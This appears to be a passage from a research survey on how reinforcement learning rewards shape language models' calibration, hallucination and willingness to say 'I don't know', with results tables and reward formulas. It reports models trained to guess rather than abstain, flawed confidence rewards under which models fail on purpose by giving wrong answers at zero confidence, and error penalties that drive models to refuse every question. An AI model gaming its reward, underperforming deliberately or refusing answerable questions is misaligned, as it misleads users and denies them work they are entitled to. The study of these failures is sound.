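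Leng and colleagues then ran the training themselves, starting with instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train both against a reward model on about 20,000 prompts. They tested the trained models on six sets of questions, asking for a direct answer or for reasoning first, and had the models rate their confidence.

To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Their figures for ordinary PPO are mixed, although they summarise it as harming calibration. For Llama3-8B, the error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in ten. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, the error rose on five of the six sets, by less than 0.02 each time, and accuracy rose on five.

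These results count against the idea that preference training necessarily produces more false answers. Most of the sets are multiple choice with no option to abstain, so a rise in accuracy means fewer false answers. For the same reason, the results can't show whether abstentions became rarer.

A model's confidence can also rise while its calibration error falls. On school mathematics with reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.8 to 73.9 per cent and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, and so rose from about 98.5 to 99.6 per cent. Calibration error would then have fallen because accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

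Leng and colleagues also tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses, and the reverse on bad ones. The other removes the confidence rating s, which runs from 0 to 1, scores the remaining answer as r, and gives a total reward of

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of recent scores. Suppose an answer scores one point below average. Stating a confidence of 0.9 then costs the model 0.8 points, while stating 0.1 earns it 0.8.

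On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy was between 76 and 77 per cent in all three. Preference-based training can therefore teach a model to express less confidence without making it less accurate. One flaw of the adjusted reward is that it is linear in the confidence s, so the expected reward is always highest at a confidence of 0 or 1. Confidence rewards based on proper scoring rules don't have this flaw.

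### Why lost calibration does not mean more false answers

People judge how sure a model is from two signals, its stated confidence and the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. The best-known evidence that post-training damages the second signal is GPT-4's loss of calibration on a multiple-choice test, which OpenAI reported in 2023. Calibration is a different quantity from the rate of false answers, so this result does not prove that RLHF causes hallucination, though writers sometimes treat it as proof.

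Suppose a base model faces many questions with four options. On each question it gives the options probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, and these match how often each option is right. Training then raises the probability of its favourite option to 99 per cent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favourite option | 60% | 99% |
| How often the favourite is right | 60% | 60% |
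| False answers, greedy decoding | 40% | 40% |
| False answers, sampling | 58% | 40% |

After training, the model is badly calibrated, but it gives no more false answers than before under greedy decoding and considerably fewer under sampling. Before training, the probability that a sampled answer is right is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42 per cent, because the model often draws an option to which it assigned a low probability. Concentrating the probability on the best option removes those errors, which is consistent with the theorem on pretraining errors.

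Lost calibration does cause a program to show more false answers if it uses the probabilities to decide when to abstain. Before training, a program that withholds any answer with a probability below 75 per cent would withhold all the answers in the example. After training, it would show nearly all of them, and 40 per cent would be false. If training has made all the probabilities more extreme in a regular way, a developer can largely correct them by rescaling. The multiple-choice test didn't withhold low-probability answers or offer an option to abstain, so GPT-4's results don't show whether training changed how often it would say "I don't know".

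The information may also remain in what the model says. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in models trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three sets of questions, the stated confidence was typically better calibrated, often with about half the calibration error.

This doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues' finding that preference training makes models state more confidence. Tian and colleagues compared two signals within the same model, and stated confidence can be the better of the two even when it is too high. The models they tested were much larger than Llama3-8B, and all are now several generations old. Still, if a model can report low confidence in a date when asked, it has some of the information it needs to abstain. If it doesn't abstain by default, that would be because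 of what training rewarded rather than a complete inability to recognise a guess.

### Reward models that misjudge unfamiliar questions

A reward model that lacks the relevant facts can also encourage guessing. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with Llama 2 7B. They measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They hypothesized that a fine-tuned model learns one general response for questions it can't answer, which is the response that did best on the unfamiliar questions in its training data.

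The first test used supervised fine-tuning. When the demonstrations paired unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" responses appeared on randomly chosen questions instead, abstention did not vary with familiarity.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if abstaining also lost 3 points and abstained if abstaining scored 0. With these scores, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0 per cent in the first case and above 60 per cent in the second. In the version published in 2025, Kang and colleagues also report support for their hypothesis from a second model, Mistral 7B.

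Kang and colleagues then applied the idea to reward models trained to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were true, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. If they were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. They argue that overly high scores are more harmful, because the language model is then rewarded for inventing facts that the reward model can't check.

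To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. The reward was 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if it was more than 60 per cent likely to be true. Because checking every response would have been too slow, they trained a reward model to predict the score. They trained one version on responses by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that could make true claims unfamiliar to Llama. They trained the other, which they call conservative, on Llama's own responses, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false and scored low.

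Kang and colleagues report these average shares of true facts:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning produced more truthful text than training on demonstrations alone, even with the reward model that overrated unfamiliar facts. The conservative reward model made the text more truthful still, and the language model trained with it stated at least as many true facts as the one trained only on demonstrations. This supports Schulman and Goldberg's argument that reinforcement learning can reduce guessing.

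The model improved without saying "I don't know". When asked about the television programme *Sam and Friends*, the model trained on demonstrations described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. After reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model, it wrote that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets. Kang and colleagues mark "short films" as false, but the second answer contains far less invented detail. Both responses attempt to answer the question, so a count of abstentions would miss the difference.

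These reward models learned from an automated fact-checker and might have learned something else from human preferences, but the same mistake could easily occur with human raters. Suppose raters compare responses from a strong model and prefer the detailed ones, whose details are mostly true. A weaker reward model can't verify those details, so it may learn to score unfamiliar details highly and then reward a language model for making them up. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that developers could reduce this risk by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, but this would only help if raters check the facts.

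## Experiments with rewards for correct answers

A correctness reward replaces the raters with a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference. Developers commonly use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train models that reason at length before answering. By Observation 1, a model that maximizes this reward never abstains. We need experiments to find out how far real training moves a model towards that optimum, and whether it changes how the model handles questions unlike those it trained on.

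### How training makes abstentions rarer

A common algorithm for this training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each response. The difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose a model writes eight responses to the birthday question, and one of its dates is right:

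| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right date | 1 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Wrong dates | 4 | 0 | −0.125 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.125 |

An abstention gets the same reward as a wrong date, 0. Because one of the five dates is correct, the dates have a total advantage of +0.375 and the three abstentions a total of −0.375. The update therefore moves probability from abstaining to answering. If all five dates had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average of 0, and the group would have had no effect.

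Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out the average effect for a wider class of rewards, in which one response has a guaranteed payoff and another earns a prize only if it succeeds. Under a correctness reward, the guaranteed payoff for abstaining is 0 and the prize is 1. If the model attempts an answer with probability h, and its attempts are right with probability p, their formula gives an expected push towards answering, from a group of n responses, of

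(n − 1) h(1 − h) p

This is never negative, so on average training does not favour abstaining. With groups of eight responses and a model that answers 70 per cent of the time, the push against abstaining is 0.735 if half the model's answers are right. If the model picks a date at random, the push is only 0.004, because about 98.5 per cent of groups contain no right date. Training therefore discourages abstaining mainly on questions where the model has partial knowledge.

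The pressure to answer also weakens as h approaches 1, because few groups then contain an abstention, but nothing pushes the model back toward abstaining. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to groups with a rare success but can't reverse that pressure when abstaining earns 0.

A question with no right answer never produces a reward, so training on it doesn't directly change the model's behavior. A model can still stop abstaining on such questions, because updates from other questions change the weights it uses for all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover in a three-billion-parameter model that judged whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one class of puzzle shifted the model's verdicts on the opposite class about as much as its verdicts on the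 same class.

In another run, they trained a coding model only on programs with bugs and rewarded it for finding them. After 30 steps it called every correct program buggy, although it had judged 80 per cent of them correct before training. This was a single run with a small model, but it suggests how practice on solvable problems could teach a model to answer everything.

### The hallucination tax

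In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this with mathematics problems that have no solution. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. In one of the examples they gave o3-mini, parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a charity race and double the amount for each further kilometre. The original asks how much they will donate for a 5-kilometre race, and the rewritten version omits the distance.

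Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged about 87 per cent of o3-mini's to be unanswerable, compared with 67 per cent of GPT-4o's. The GPT-4o problems that failed the check often still had a solution or were obviously broken. The researchers named the dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) and set aside 246 human-verified problems for testing.

The experiments used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained with PPO for 200 steps. PPO compares a response's reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average, but the reward for abstaining still tends to fall below that prediction when the model has some chance of being right. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001,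 so guessing could increase a lot.

In ordinary training every problem had an answer, and "I don't know" earned 0. The researchers then tested the models on SUM, on 600 human-labelled unanswerable word problems from UMWP, and on 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. Refusal rates fell for all four models. The only fall Song and colleagues state in numbers is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, from 30 to 8 per cent. After training, most of the other rates were 0 or 1 per cent.

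Song and colleagues write in their abstract that training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80 per cent. This is a relative fall. They report that the models' average refusal rates before training were between 0 and 20 per cent, so the models already answered at least four in five unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning removed most of the remaining refusals, but it accounts for only a minority of the invented answers.

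Every problem ended with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. Only that exact phrase in the box counted as a refusal, so a response that explained what was missing and then boxed a number counted as an answer. The fall in refusals is more striking because the models had explicit permission to abstain.

### Adding problems that have no answer

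Song and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" earned 1 and anything else earned 0. These are the refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on the mixture:

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
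| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Accuracy usually fell little or not at all. On MATH-500, three models were as accurate as before and Llama's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. On the school problems of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90 to 85 per cent. The largest drops, of 3 to 10 points, were on a competition with only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell by 10 points there without learning to refuse unanswerable mathematics, so chance may explain part of the drop.

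The remedy left the scoring of solvable problems unchanged. A model that knows a problem has a solution but can't find it still does best to guess. The mixture helps only if the model suspects that there may be no solution. Suppose it gives that possibility a probability u, and would solve the problem with probability c if it were solvable. Abstaining then has an expected reward of u and answering has one of (1 − u)c, so answering is better only when

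c > u/(1 − u)

If the model can't distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, u is the share of training problems that are unsolvable. If that share is 10 per cent, the model should answer whenever c is above 11 per cent. At 30 per cent the threshold rises to 43 per cent, and at 50 per cent the model should answer only if it is certain to be right. A mix of solvable and unsolvable problems can therefore create a confidence threshold even when wrong answers aren't penalized.

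In practice, a model can often detect that a fact is missing, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller than in this worst case. Song and colleagues found that when half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent, and Llama's from about 36 to 25. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50 and 53 per cent in every mixture they tried.

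Song and colleagues concluded from the high scores on SelfAware that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and they tested accuracy only on mathematics. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100 per cent on SelfAware. The result shows that abstention spread well beyond mathematics, but the models may also have declined questions they could have answered.

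### Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some ask about things nobody knows, and others rest on a false premise, call for a personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or are unclear about what the user wants. Many lack necessary details, such as a question about a dog's dose of medicine that doesn't give the dog's weight. For three sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

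A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. The definition of abstention was broad and could include answers with suitable caveats and corrections of a false premise, such as pointing out that leopards don't have wings. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

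Kirichenko and colleagues report that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. This figure is the average drop in percentage points across two pairs of models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on 46 per cent of the questions, compared with 66 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on which it was built. The reasoning model s1.1 abstained on 43 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for its base, Qwen2.5 32B. Both reasoning models were more accurate than their counterparts on answerable questions.

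Neither pair isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models were trained by distillation, or supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. If those demonstrations nearly always end in a definite answer, the student learns from log loss to give one, just as a model does when it copies an expert who knows more. The stronger model may have acquired the habit through reinforcement learning, but the student's training used no reward.

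A cleaner comparison comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The first stage used demonstrations. The second used direct preference optimisation, which trains on human or AI comparisons without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found these average rates:

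| Version | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After demonstrations | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference optimisation | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning reduced abstention by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger, a small fraction of the difference between the distilled models and their counterparts. The preference stage raised abstention by 10 points at both sizes, which is evidence against the idea that training on preferences necessarily suppresses "I don't know". However, Tülu's training data included the training portion of one of the benchmark's datasets, so part of that gain may come from practice on similar questions.

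The Tülu results agree with those of Song and colleagues in direction but not in size. Tülu's developers had already taught it to abstain on some kinds of question, and the broad definition of abstention covers both plain refusals and answers with caveats, so it would miss a change from one to the other. The two projects also used different data and training settings. A correctness reward favours answering in both, but how much abstention remains evidently depends on the rest of the training.

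Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long a single model, s1.1, could reason, by cutting it off after between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it solved more problems, but its abstention rate did not improve on one set of mathematics questions and fell on another. For OpenAI's o1, the abstention rate on science questions was 63 per cent at the low setting for reasoning effort, 78 per cent at the medium setting and 60 per cent at the high one. The setting made almost no difference on two sets of mathematics questions.

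The models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that didn't appear in the final answer. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. In the AbstentionBench tests, a system prompt that told models when to decline made them abstain more. Both findings suggest that at least some of the drop in abstention comes from what the models have learned to write, since they still have the information they would need to abstain.

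### Comparisons of finished reasoning models

Other researchers have compared released models before and after training for reasoning, and their results conflict. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, and several smaller models with their distilled versions. The reasoning models gave many more untruthful answers on three benchmarks. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on the stages of training. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning became more accurate on factual questions, while those trained only by reinforcement learning or only by distillation tended to become less accurate.

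Accuracy doesn't show whether abstention changed, because it stays the same when a model replaces "I don't know" with a wrong date or a wrong date with "I don't know". The models in each pair also differ in more than the reward. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, warns that data, rewards and optimisation all change together in such comparisons. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the effect of complete training pipelines on hallucination as disputed, but states without reservation that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain.

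*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, 2026) reports that current methods of improving reasoning also increase tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. This resembles a failure to abstain, because the right response may be to say that no suitable tool is available.

### Questions whose answers exist

Most of these experiments use unanswerable questions as a substitute for questions whose answers a model doesn't know, but a correctness reward affects the two differently. When an answer exists, a lucky guess earns a reward, so training directly discourages abstention. Ordinary training sets contain no unanswerable problems, so a model can become less likely to abstain on them only as a side effect of training on answerable ones. Tests with unanswerable problems could therefore underestimate the effect on questions such as an obscure person's birthday. They could also overestimate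 it, because a model might learn to recognise what it doesn't know without learning to notice that a mathematics problem omits a distance.

Search agents, which look for information before they answer, provide a closer test. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. The test questions all come from standard sets with known answers, but an agent that fails to find the evidence can reply that it doesn't have enough information.

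With a plain correctness reward, the agents almost never abstained. One that started reinforcement learning directly from the instruction-tuned model answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly and abstained on 0.5 per cent, so it was wrong on about 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same model abstained before training, so these figures don't measure how much the reward changed its behaviour.

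They also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data. They did this both for agents that started directly and for agents that had a "cold start", meaning supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 searches by a stronger model before reinforcement learning:

| Unanswerable share | Correct, direct start | Abstained, direct start | Correct, cold start | Abstained, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
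| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

With a direct start, the remedy led to over-refusal. At 30 per cent, wrong answers fell from about 52 to 17 per cent of the total, but correct answers also fell by more than a third. This fits the threshold u/(1 − u). An agent that can't tell which questions are unanswerable should decline those it has less than a 43 per cent chance of getting right, which could be a large share if it is right about half the time. Since these were factual questions with answers, the result also strengthens the doubt about Song and colleagues' scores on SelfAware.

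With a cold start, the unanswerable questions had almost no effect on the agents. The way GRPO works may explain this. After fine-tuning on demonstrations without refusals, the agent abstained on none of the test questions. If it never abstains on an unanswerable training question either, every response in the group earns 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Even an agent that abstained 0.2 per cent of the time would produce an abstention in only about 1.6 per cent of groups of eight. Goldberg had warned of this problem. It may also have affected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in Song and colleagues' experiment, where the model began to refuse reliably only when at least 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable.

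A developer can avoid this by making sure the model sometimes abstains before reinforcement learning begins. When Zhang and colleagues included refusals in 10 per cent of the demonstrations, abstention after fine-tuning rose from 0 to 11 per cent. *Abstain-R1* (2026) combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions and explaining what is missing. During reinforcement learning, abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones both rose, but abstention rose much more.

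The models in these experiments are small. Song and colleagues' largest had 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' had 7 billion. In the stage-by-stage comparisons, abstention fell least in the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu, though it fell only one point more in the smaller Tülu. This is a reason not to assume that a much larger model would lose nearly all its abstentions, as the small Qwen and Llama models did, but one pair of sizes can't establish a trend.

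## Experiments that reward abstention or penalise errors

If models guess because a correctness reward gives errors and abstentions the same score, giving errors a lower score should make models guess less. Several groups have tested this by changing the reward and keeping the rest of training largely the same.

### Rewards with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they trained the same models with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an abstention or an error. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this second scheme gives the same updates as 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

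In the earlier group of one right birthday, four wrong dates and three abstentions, each abstention scores 0.125 below the average under a correctness reward. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.375, so each abstention scores 0.375 above it and becomes more probable.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar sets. In some tests the models could consult documents from a search, and in others they had to answer from memory. These are Llama's average results:

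| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, no further training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| From memory, correctness reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| From memory, ternary reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| With documents, no further training | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| With documents, correctness reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| With documents, ternary reward | 44% | 19% | 37% |

When Llama answered from memory, the correctness reward eliminated abstentions and raised the share of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. The claim's third step predicts this behaviour, but the reward did not include likelihood. Changing the score for an error reversed the behaviour.

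The ternary reward made the model abstain selectively. When the model was given documents, this reward raised abstention by 37 percentage points and lowered correct answers by 8 points, compared with the correctness reward. Random abstention at that rate would have lowered correct answers by about 19 points, since the model trained with the correctness reward was right 52 per cent of the time. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5 per cent of questions and got the other 15.5 per cent wrong, while the model trained with the correctness reward got nearly all of them wrong.

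Raising the score for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, which moves Chow's threshold from 25 to 75 per cent, also had the expected effect. On CRAG with documents, abstention rose from 15 to 34 per cent and wrong answers fell from 27 to 16 per cent. Wei and colleagues recommend a score of 0 because it gave the highest "truthfulness", but they define truthfulness as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same rule as the reward with that score.

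Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for errors, λ, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. When an error scored −1 (λ = 1), the model was right on 77.5 per cent of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5 per cent. The other 3 per cent or so were errors and badly formatted responses. It abstained on about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easy ones.

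The results on mathematics were similar but less clear-cut. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH:

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% | 11% | Near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 63% | 3% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and cost about one point of correct answers. A penalty of 10 cost 26 points.

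Training on the puzzles went wrong when the penalty was very large. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97 per cent around step 80 before falling to 10 per cent by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle and so scored 0. This was a failure of training and not the best response to the penalty, because the model trained with λ = 10 scored 0.559 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues graded it with the same penalty of 20.

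In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), correct answers scored 1, errors −1, and the score for abstaining varied. The questions came from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the usual four options. These are the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses for two small models:

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
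|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues included no correctness reward, but their score of −0.5 for abstaining is a good substitute. A random choice among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so abstaining never scores higher on average than guessing, and both models stopped abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the changes in abstention were much larger.

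The same approach failed on open-ended mathematics. Granite abstained on only 0.03 per cent of the problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards. It had produced too few abstentions to reinforce, as had some of Zhang and colleagues' search agents.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also let the model answer every question and reward it for stating how likely the answer is to be right. A person or a program can then ignore answers with low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

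a − (s − a)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score. Suppose the model's answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected reward is p² − (s − p)². This is highest when s equals p, so the model does best to state its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

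This reward still favours a guess over "I don't know", but only by a tiny amount when the model knows nothing. An honest guess at an obscure birthday has an expected reward of (1/365)², or 0.0000075, compared with 0.0027 under a correctness reward. A refusal with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

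| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question it trained on, with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, its calibration error was 0.21, half the base model's but still large. For comparison, Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether answers from the model trained with the correctness reward were right. This predictor's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets.

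MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), a plain-language account from the researchers' university, says that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model. The table supports this only for the datasets other than HotpotQA and mathematics. On HotpotQA, the correctness reward reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose more than confidence. On mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.26, and RLCR reduced it to 0.10.

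### When a confidence reward encourages wrong answers

A badly designed confidence reward can create a new reason to avoid answering. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. If the reward gives too much weight to calibration, that answer can score higher than an honest attempt.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this flaw. To avoid it, the expected reward for an honest answer must never fall as the answer's chance of being right, p, rises. RLCR meets this condition because its expected reward is p². If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50 per cent. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns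 more by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, this happens when p is below about 65 per cent.

Tan and colleagues then trained small models with each reward. These are the shares of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA with passages removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
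| Correctness with Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two flawed rewards reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. Even a sound reward can train a model badly. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores passes the test, but it reduced accuracy on the easy problems in that set to 33 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a reward for correctness alone.

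Confidence rewards and ternary rewards are closely related. Suppose a grader picks a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and treats the model as having answered only if its stated confidence s exceeds t. A right answer then scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer scores s − s²/2 and a wrong one −s²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − s)² and −s², which are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. RLCR therefore trains the model for every threshold at once, so users can choose a threshold after training.

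### How an error penalty can lead to total refusal

The calculations behind Chow's threshold assume that training finds the best policy. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions training can instead drive a model to refuse every question, including those it would answer correctly.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5 and an abstention scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 82 per cent. Half the questions are familiar to the model, which gets 90 per cent of these right and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Answering a familiar question earns 0.45 points on average, while answering an unfamiliar one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer the familiar questions and decline the rest.

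At first, however, the model answers nearly everything and loses about 1.5 points per answer. It can improve its score most quickly by answering less often on all questions. If the same internal signal controls the decision on every question, the heavy losses on unfamiliar questions also make the model answer familiar ones less often.

A model that abstains too much has trouble recovering, because reinforcement learning uses only the responses that the model writes. If the model answers one time in a thousand, nearly every response is an abstention with a score of 0, so training almost never reinforces answering familiar questions, even though doing so would score higher.

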